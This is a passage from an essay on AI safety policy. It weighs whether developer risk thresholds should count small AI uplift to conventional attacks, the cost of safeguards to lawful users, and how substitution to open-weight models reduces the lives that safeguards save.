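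People who would reserve thresholds for mass-casualty weapons can argue that expected deaths leave out much of what makes a catastrophe bad. An attack that killed 10,000 people could overwhelm hospitals and disrupt a country for years, whereas societies have repeatedly recovered from bombings and shootings. They can also argue that a threshold is useful only if it triggers a suitable safeguard. Protecting a model's files from foreign spies, for example, does little to stop a lone bomber using the public chatbot. And if a two-point uplift with ordinary weapons triggered the strictest safeguards, most capable models might qualify, and developers would have to either restrict products that millions of people use lawfully or ignore the threshold.

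Those who want to count small increments can reply that people attempt ordinary attacks every year, so even a modest uplift is likely to hurt someone. A developer that considers each release and each attack separately may never find a large increase in harm, although the total could be large. A low threshold could also trigger safeguards short of the strictest, such as better responses when a user has expressed violent intent or human review of that user's account, without restricting most questions about guns.

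This reply answers the practical objection fairly well, because that objection is mainly about the burden of the safeguards. A separate, lower threshold for conventional weapons would make sense if it triggered lighter safeguards and was based on expected harm across all attempts.

The developer would still have to estimate how many deaths its safeguards could prevent. If half the attackers would switch to an open-weight model that helped them just as much, perfect safeguards on the first model would save 10 lives a year instead of 20. That still equals the death toll of the rare attack in the example, and the safeguards would be justified if they seriously inconvenienced few lawful users.
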